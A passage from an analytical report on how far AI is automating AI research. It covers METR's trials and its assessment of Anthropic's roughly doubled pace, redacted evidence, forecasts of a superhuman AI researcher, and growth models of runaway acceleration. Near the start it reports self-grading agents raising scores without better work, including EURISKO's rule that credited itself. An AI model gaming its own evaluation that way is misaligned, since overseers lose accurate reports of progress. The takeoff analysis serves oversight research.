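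The loop is also narrow. Rewriting the code around the underlying model does not produce a new model, so in the terms of catalytic networks the model is "food", an input supplied from outside. People also set the goal and control the tests. On AI4AI-Bench, which tests how well agents improve AI systems, most agents do not change the core learning algorithm.

Agents that grade themselves can raise their scores without doing better work, a problem researchers have known about for decades. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that wrote and evaluated its own rules. One rule added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful. Its score rose almost to the maximum, though it had discovered nothing important. AIDE² uses hidden tests, which have reduced this kind of cheating but not ended it.

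### Trials with human researchers

Tests of AI working alone do not measure its uplift, the factor by which it raises the output of a researcher or team. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, yet they believed it had made them faster. AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the mistaken belief is still a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

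METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI speeds up developers. The data are a poor measure of the size of the speed-up, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

One way around this problem is to compare two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

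Trials like this could replace the staff survey that Cunningham and colleagues used to estimate loop strength. By their calculation, self-sustaining acceleration requires research effort to grow by about 15 per cent for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1.8-fold gain in all research effort would meet that requirement only if the two models were less than four points apart. But the pilot covers a single optimisation task, and the gain may be smaller for work such as choosing experiments.

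### Tasks without a clear score

AI agents can finish very large projects when progress is easy to check. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a test by METR and Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. The METR report also found agents significantly weaker at tasks that need strategic judgement.

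Automatic scoring can overstate ability even in software. SWE-bench, a popular test, gives an AI real bugs to fix and runs each project's own checks on the result. METR found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. An AI that scores 90 per cent may therefore produce an acceptable fix only about 45 per cent of the time.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the same bias affects time horizons. He compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may arise because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas real assignments can be vague or impossible. If more than a fifth of the assignments were impossible, no AI could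 reach 80 per cent success on them.

An error in the automated share that looks small can come with a much larger error in the estimated chance of closure. In the earlier illustration of a research cycle with 20 independent tasks, suppose that 16 tasks have clear scores and AI can do each with probability 0.95. For the other four, which depend on judgement, the probability is 0.3. A test made up only of scored tasks would put the automated share at 95 per cent and the chance that AI can do the whole cycle at 36 per cent. The true figures are 82 per cent and about 0.4 per cent.

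The error also affects how much automation can speed up research before closure. If every task is needed in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour raises research capacity at most 20-fold when people do 5 per cent of tasks, and at most 5.6-fold when they do 18 per cent.

Even if AI could do all 16 scored tasks every time, the chance of completing the cycle would rise only to 0.8 per cent. Raising the probability on the four judgement tasks from 0.3 to 0.6 instead would bring it to nearly 6 per cent, but a test without such tasks would not measure this improvement.

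## What is observed inside AI companies

Research inside an AI company includes the vague goals and judgement calls that tests tend to leave out. The companies can therefore see better than outsiders how much of their work AI does and whether progress is speeding up, but they choose which figures to publish. Most of the detailed public evidence is about Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in 2026.

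### How much code AI writes

In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads work on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code, and an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon said the same. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI wrote between 70 and 90 per cent of the code across the company. Figures from elsewhere were much lower. Microsoft's chief executive put the company's share at about 30 per cent in April 2025, and a study in *Science* found that AI wrote about 29 per cent of new American code in one widely used programming language.

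Anthropic later published a more careful count. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the lines merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The count is probably low, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code, and some of the remaining lines came from other programs. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code.

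Code output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, but in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of those lines, the other 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times the daily total for 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then, so Claude or other programs probably produced much of that 20 per cent too.

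Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. As for quality, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by May 2026. Claude succeeded without needing correction in 76 per cent of sessions on the most open-ended coding problems in May, up from 26 per cent six months earlier, though another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded.

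### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Writing code takes up only part of a researcher's time. Suppose it takes 40 per cent, and AI does four fifths of it instantly. The researcher saves 32 per cent of the working week and finishes projects about 1.5 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes a quarter of the time saved, the researcher is only about 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and none of it needed checking, the researcher would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

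Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: when one part of a process speeds up, the total time still depends on the other parts. Human tasks impose the same limit in the growth models, and here it applies to one person's week. Anthropic has already run into it. As Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff had far more ideas for projects than the company could pursue. Anthropic responded by automating some of the review, and Claude now checks every proposed change. When the company tested the same check on old code, it found that the check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

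Some of the extra code is also worth less than the code people used to write. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody had been willing to spend that long on it, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

The larger gap between code and research is in deciding what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from users in general and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Anthropic's own researchers show a similar pattern. In the next-step test described earlier, Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time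 at moments when the researcher had taken a detour. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

Anthropic argues that this gap matters less than it seems. It says big new ideas arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Claude is good at that kind of work, so people can concentrate on directing many more projects at once. This is a reasonable argument that progress can speed up a lot while people still make the decisions, but it doesn't show that the loop could run without them.

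### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies report how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how each company divides its computing power. The first measure covers research as well as code. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. In between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At AL4, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

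According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

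By August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work. It did not work entirely on its own in any category.

The automated share, α, therefore depends on how much human involvement the definition allows. If it counts only work that AI does with no human involved, α is zero on this scale. If it also counts work that AI leads, α is 26 per cent, and if it includes work on which AI collaborates, α is over 90 per cent. A RAF set requires AI to do every task without a human. No step of Anthropic's research loop met that standard in August 2026, although a person may have contributed no more than a quick approval to some steps.

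The rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months could reflect only a modest improvement in Claude, because tasks move up the scale in whole levels and many may have been just short of "leads" in February. The sample also comes from written records, so it may miss work that leaves few traces, such as a conversation that settles which idea to drop.

Suppose AI did 26 per cent of research tasks with unlimited labour and gave no help with the rest. Under the growth models' ceiling formula given earlier, research capacity would be multiplied by at most 1.35 if every task were needed in fixed proportions, and by at most about 2.2 if σ were 0.61. Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

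### What staff say about their own productivity

The fourfold uplift that Cunningham and colleagues used in their estimate of the loop's strength came from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. Anthropic asked them how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of project they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought about the biases in their estimates.

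People may also have understood the question differently. A researcher who spends half the week on tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, and the other half on tasks it doesn't affect, is 1.8 times as productive overall, but the tenfold gain is easier to notice. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that with a true fourfold uplift, Anthropic would gain as much from its AI as from having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings, reading and thinking. The essay considers it very unlikely that the AI systems were that useful.

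METR (2026) had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Anthropic had used the survey in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. In its review of that report, METR noted that too few people had answered, the questions offered too few gradations, their wording could influence the answers, and its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this conclusion on other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before research is fully automated.

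By November 2026 the reported gains were much larger. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) mentions reports from Anthropic staff that internal models gave an uplift of about 12 times. If people exaggerated by the same factor both times, the threefold rise since March could be real even if both figures are too high. But the reports were informal, and nobody knows whether the staff who made them resembled the 130 people who answered the poll.

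Even an accurate 12-fold uplift would not make progress 12 times as fast, because experiments also need chips. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, four times the labour speeds up progress by a factor of 2.1, and 12 times the labour speeds it up by a factor of 3.9.

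### Anthropic's threshold of twice the earlier pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. First, Anthropic must observe, or expect to observe, its models' overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the change.

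According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was also less sure than before about the risks.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version of the report, which METR was able to read. In it, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

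In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The week METR published the review, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned IPO that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already met that threshold.

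A factor of exactly two matters for company policy because it triggers precautions, but no published estimate is nearly precise enough to distinguish 2 from 1.97.

### METR's investigation

METR published its findings on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the investigation. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data.

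The material Anthropic shared with METR went well beyond anything the company publishes. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list, which includes scores for unreleased models, the computing power used at different stages of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely search the company's systems or use its unreleased models.

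The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
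| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as would have taken nearly two at its earlier pace. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa, most but not all of the METR staff involved held this view.

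The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, may be more informative than the confidence interval because it shows how much the result depends on the method of analysis, while the confidence interval covers only chance variation within one method. At the low end of that range, there was hardly any acceleration.

METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The difference matters because a change in how companies prepare for benchmarks can look like a change in the pace of research.

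Mowshowitz notes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared, with the same pace of progress before and after. Recent unreleased models fit that pattern much less well, and including them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only public releases could therefore miss an acceleration for months.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But this finding, like the main estimate, is better supported for tasks with clear answers than for the messier work that people still do.

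### What Anthropic removed

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything not already public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and could disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It also published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

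The redactions cover some of the points that matter most for estimating a threshold. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for believing that AI caused most of the current acceleration. Readers can partly check the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR's explanation of it.

METR's word deserves some weight because METR was not paid, said openly how much evidence was missing, and contradicted Anthropic's public statement about the factor of two. The missing evidence might not settle the matter, though. METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation and thinks Congress should subpoena the company for the full version.

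### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. Lorica reports that METR is confident the change is not explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training.

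But companies also use chips for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that these chips account for much of the acceleration METR attributes to AI. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for those tests. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this extra computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

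Greenblatt's model shows why the effect is so large. The table lists ways to double the pace of software progress, with both inputs measured relative to their earlier trends.

| Research computing power | Research labour needed | Pace from the extra labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

If a company doubled both inputs, the extra labour alone would raise the pace by about 46 per cent, less than half of the total gain. Tadepalli's conclusion doesn't depend on these exponents, because extra chips account for part of the gain in any model where labour and experiments complement each other.

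AI can fairly be credited with the acceleration that came from the extra chips too, if the company would not otherwise have used them for research. But this doesn't help with the question of a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. A company could still move some of its existing chips from other uses to research, though only until it ran out of chips to move.

Cotra reasons in the opposite direction, from the doubled pace to the uplift that researchers must be getting. The calculation has three steps:

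1. Capabilities improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If only the algorithms improve faster, their progress has to more than double for the total to double. Suppose algorithms used to contribute half of all progress. They would then have to improve three times as fast. If they contributed two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
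2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which gives an uplift of four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months at the higher pace, Cotra estimates that the uplift has to be about ten times.

This is close to the 12 times that staff reported, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. But the second step leaves out any extra chips for experiments. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must be 6.3 times as great if research computing power stays on trend, but only 2.5 times as great if that power also rises to 2.5 times its trend. The same doubled pace could therefore come from a very large uplift or a moderate one, and the figures needed to tell which are not public.

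The condition Cunningham and colleagues derived requires the natural logarithm of research effort to rise by more than 1/6.5 for each index point. An uplift of 12 would raise that logarithm by about 2.48 if labour were the whole of research effort. The uplift would then satisfy the condition only if the models behind it scored less than about 16 points (2.48 × 6.5) above those that gave no benefit.

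### A doubled pace and a rising pace

The index helps distinguish faster progress from self-sustaining acceleration. Its scores rise by roughly the same number of points each time training computing power is multiplied by a given factor, so a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the computing power that older methods would have needed to reach the same scores. If the line gets steeper once, growth is faster but still exponential. What growth theorists call acceleration requires the line to keep getting steeper.

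METR's main estimate compares two slopes, so it is an average over about a year. Three quite different paths would produce the same estimate. In the table, 1 is the pace before October 2025.

| Path | Pace during the first year | Progress in the first year | Progress in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A burst that fades | Falls from 3 to 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A permanent step | Stays at 2 | 2 | 2 |
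| A steady rise | Climbs from 1 to 3 | 2 | 4 |

A burst might come from an unusually large model, or from a new generation of AI that makes the improvements it can and then runs out of them. A permanent step might come from tools that give researchers a lasting boost. Only the steady rise looks like acceleration, and even then it would not be self-sustaining if the company's own spending caused it. Measurements within the first year could in principle distinguish the paths, but only a few models appear each year, and small errors in their scores would obscure the difference.

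AI uplift has to grow a great deal each year to keep progress at twice its old pace, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose research effort used to triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. In Jones's model, doubling the pace of progress uses up ideas twice as fast, so effort has to grow ninefold a year. If hiring and new chips still provide a threefold rise, AI has to provide another threefold rise every year, and progress would still not accelerate any further. Cotra makes the same point about labour, arguing that the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so uplift must keep increasing to maintain the new pace.

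Suppose the company stops hiring and buying chips. If the uplift from AI still tripled every year, progress would only continue at its old pace. A laboratory whose progress had doubled could therefore be well short of self-sustaining acceleration. Its AI would have to improve research fast enough to replace all the growth that used to come from new staff and chips, and then keep raising the pace. Nobody can observe this directly at Anthropic, where staff and computing power were both still growing.

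## Forecasts of a crossing and the signs that would show it

No company has held its staff and chips fixed to see whether its AI alone would keep progress accelerating, so forecasters have to extrapolate from laboratories that are adding staff and chips while their AI improves. Their forecasts range from about a year to several decades, partly because they are forecasting different events.

### Forecasts from before 2026

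One of the most precisely worded forecasts, though already old, comes from a pilot survey that METR (2025) published in August 2025. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records in general forecasting contests. METR asked them about effective compute, a measure that combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If a model is trained with twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

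The question was whether, in any two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. The experts gave this threefold acceleration a median probability of 20 per cent, and the superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. The last period that counts begins in January 2027, so progress at twice the old pace in 2027 and four times the old pace in 2028 would just qualify. An acceleration caused by a burst of spending on chips would also count, although both groups thought that unlikely.

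METR also asked what evidence would change these forecasts. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 per cent, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5 per cent. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more doubtful. These medians are not robust, because on several questions the 18 participants disagreed by orders of magnitude, and some seem to have understood the definitions differently.

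*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long AI would take to go from matching a top company's best engineer at coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at everything. The median estimate is about a year, with wide uncertainty, assuming no increase in the computing power used for training. This is close to a forecast of a software intelligence explosion, but it takes as given that AI reaches the coding milestone in March 2027.

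Broader surveys of AI researchers gave much later dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a 2023 survey whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. In the same survey, the date for full automation of labour was 2116. The wording of a question can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. Few forecasts in this field have reached their target dates, so there is little record of who forecasts well.

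None of these forecasts could use the data that came out of AI companies in 2026.

### Forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic

Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This is a forecast of closure, and it could come true even if each successor took longer to build than the last.

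Several forecasters brought their dates forward because METR found in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning roughly an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50 per cent. Now the whole group thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

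They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of work AI leads at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's own model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

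The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods all rely on about a year of data from one company. The earliest date also relies on the few runs of Lifland and colleagues' model that fit METR's estimate, which the model had predicted badly. The group took that estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the version of their model with the fastest progress had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November 2026. When the group also required the runs to show a smaller effect in May, the dates moved later.

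Other informed people had missed the speed-up too. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, as putting the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting.

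### Cotra's extrapolation

The shortest route from METR's finding to an explosion is an extrapolation by Cotra, who calls it naive:

1. About a year of progress took AI's effect on the pace from modest to a doubling.
2. At the doubled pace, another year's worth of progress takes six months. If that much progress doubles the pace again, the next doubling comes after six months.
3. The doubling after that takes three months, the next takes six weeks, and so on.
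4. These times add up to one year, at which point capabilities would be infinite.

Cotra expects software to reach some ceiling before then, but thinks the ceiling is very far away.

This result depends on the assumption that every doubling of the pace needs the same amount of progress. Suppose instead that each doubling needs more than the one before.

| Progress needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time for the next four doublings, in months | Infinite after |
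|---|---|---|
| The same | 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 | 1 year |
| 1.5 times as much | 6, 4.5, 3.4, 2.5 | 2 years |
| Twice as much | 6, 6, 6, 6 | Never |
| Three times as much | 6, 9, 13.5, 20 | Never |

Only one doubling has happened so far, which is too little data to tell which row is right. Even in the third row, the pace after two years would be 32 times the pace before AI helped.

In the growth law dA/dt = A^φ, the first row amounts to assuming that φ is already above one. If a year's progress at the old pace triples A and doubles the growth rate, then 3^(φ−1) = 2, which makes φ about 1.63. Growing staff and chip budgets probably caused part of the first doubling, but they cannot do the same for a doubling that takes six weeks, so AI would have to make up the difference. A large training run also takes three months, so progress could keep to this timetable only if most of it came from something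 faster, such as refining existing models.

The extrapolation also assumes that nothing outside the laboratory slows progress, but Cunningham and colleagues point to political and social barriers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If progress still depends on more computing power, even small obstacles to releasing new models would slow it by holding back the revenue that pays for chips.

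Such barriers matter less for a loop that depends only on better software and uses chips a company already has. Cunningham and colleagues also consider it plausible that AI agents will stay less effective at major breakthroughs than at improvements a benchmark can measure, and the software-only loop is more exposed to this limit. The pace of progress might then stop doubling once the measurable improvements ran short.

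### What companies could measure

Better measurements could replace some of this guesswork. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, mostly for companies to track. Some concern how well people oversee AI research, and others are relevant to a threshold for runaway progress. Cunningham and colleagues list the data they would need to calculate the strength of the feedback loop.

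| Measurement | Proposed by | What it would help pin down |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Chan and colleagues | How fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Chan and colleagues | Whether AI can do the judgement tasks that closure requires |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Chan and colleagues | How much of the loop can run without a person |
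| How computing power divides between uses | Both | How much research effort depends on AI labour and on experiments |
| Trials comparing newer models with older ones | Cunningham and colleagues | The gain in research effort per point of capability |
| Training computing power of models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | The speed of algorithmic progress, and so the return to research |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Cunningham and colleagues | How much better algorithms help when chips are fixed |

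Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. For example, Cunningham and colleagues cite a report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for coding grew 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, this could mean a rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

A company that knew what share of its research budget went to AI labour could learn from the trend. If spending is efficient, that share measures how strongly research effort responds to more AI labour. If the share falls as AI labour gets cheaper and more plentiful, and tasks are complements, the remaining human tasks are holding research back. If the share instead holds steady or rises, AI is taking over new tasks fast enough to stay useful.

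One of the standard calculations also fails when it matters most, at the start of an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, but they note that this is valid only while efficiency grows at a steady rate. Suppose both have been tripling every year, so the return is one, and AI suddenly makes research effort grow ninefold a year. Efficiency takes time to respond, so at first the calculation gives 0.5, although the true return has not changed. A laboratory that relied on it could wrongly conclude that research was running out of ideas.

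The threshold that concerns AISI is full automation, and the main sign of it would be that people no longer set research priorities or decide which results to pursue, as they still did in November 2026. Evidence of that change would bear on closure, but it would not show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

### Varying researchers and chips separately

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised experiment that could separate the effects of staff and chips, which past data cannot do. The calculation below shows possible results, assuming labour initially accounts for 55 per cent of research effort and computing power for 45 per cent.

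| Elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power | Twice the labour | Twice the computing power | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

Each entry is research capacity as a multiple of its starting level. Doubling the labour would barely distinguish a laboratory with an elasticity of 1 from one with 2.5. A tenfold increase would distinguish all three cases, so the experiment needs large differences in labour between teams. A laboratory could not realistically hire ten times as many people for a trial, but it might be able to run ten times as many AI agents.

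Doubling both inputs together would measure λ, the exponent that allows for duplicated work. If progress became only 1.5 times as fast, λ would be about 0.6. With an estimate of r, the ratio of λ to β, this would also give β and show how quickly an automated laboratory would speed up or slow down. A short trial could not measure β directly, because ideas get harder to find over years. It could also miss limits that appear only when a whole company, rather than one team, tries to use ten times as much labour.

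### Would the loop slow down before it sped up?

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a phase transition, which can serve as a warning. Similarly, a ball nudged from the bottom of a bowl rolls back, but it takes longer to return if the bowl is flatter, and it does not return at all if the bowl is completely flat. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and ecologists look for it in lakes that may suddenly turn murky with algae.

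In the simplest case

dx/dt = −kx

where x is the distance from the resting point and k is the speed of recovery. After a year, a fraction e^(−k) of any disturbance remains. If k falls from 1 to 0.1, that fraction rises from 37 to 90 per cent. If random shocks keep arriving at the same strength, the variance of x becomes ten times as large. An observer can look for both changes without knowing where the critical point lies.

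A research loop has no resting point, but below the threshold it can have a trend to return to. Suppose staff and chips grow at a steady rate n, and a lucky discovery puts algorithmic efficiency 10 per cent ahead of its trend. The next improvements are then harder to find, so the lead shrinks. In Jones's model it shrinks at the rate

(1 − φ) × g

where g is the growth rate of efficiency, and φ now includes the help that AI gives to research. If g stayed the same, recovery would slow to nothing as φ approached one, exactly as the theory of critical slowing down predicts.

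But a stronger loop also raises g, whose steady value is λn/(1 − φ). Substituting this into the formula cancels the two factors of (1 − φ), so the speed of recovery is λn however close the loop is to its threshold. The table uses λ = 0.5 and outside inputs that triple every year.

| φ | Steady growth rate, relative to φ = 0.5 | Time for a lead to halve, if growth has reached its steady rate | Time for a lead to halve, if growth is still at its old rate |
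|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.3 years | 63 years |

Critical slowing down appears only if the loop strengthens faster than the growth rate can adjust. That could well happen in AI research, but there would be little time to detect it. With data from a dozen model releases, the standard error on a persistence of 37 per cent would be about 27 percentage points.

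The sign is no more useful when staff and chips are fixed, because growth below the threshold then fades towards zero and leads shrink slowly even when the loop is weak. If φ is 0.5 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, a lead takes 1.8 years to halve and another 3.6 years to halve again. An observer could easily mistake this slow decline for a sign that a critical point is near.

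### A more direct test

The pace of progress does change before the crossing. As the table shows, the same growth in staff and chips supports five times as much growth in efficiency at φ = 0.9 as at φ = 0.5. A rising pace is therefore an early sign that the loop is getting stronger, but by itself it doesn't show whether the pace will level off.

To find out, one has to subtract the part of the rise that came from outside. In Jones's model, the average value of φ over a period is

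φ = 1 + (rise in ln g − part due to outside inputs) / (rise in ln A)

Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, and the growth rate ends the year 20 per cent higher than it began. Outside inputs have also tripled, and with λ at 0.5 they would have raised the growth rate by 73 per cent on their own if ideas had not become harder to find. The formula gives

φ = 1 + (0.18 − 0.55) / 1.10 ≈ 0.67

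Progress has sped up, but it would slow if the company stopped hiring and buying chips. The growth rate would have to rise by more than 73 per cent within the year to pass the test with these inputs.

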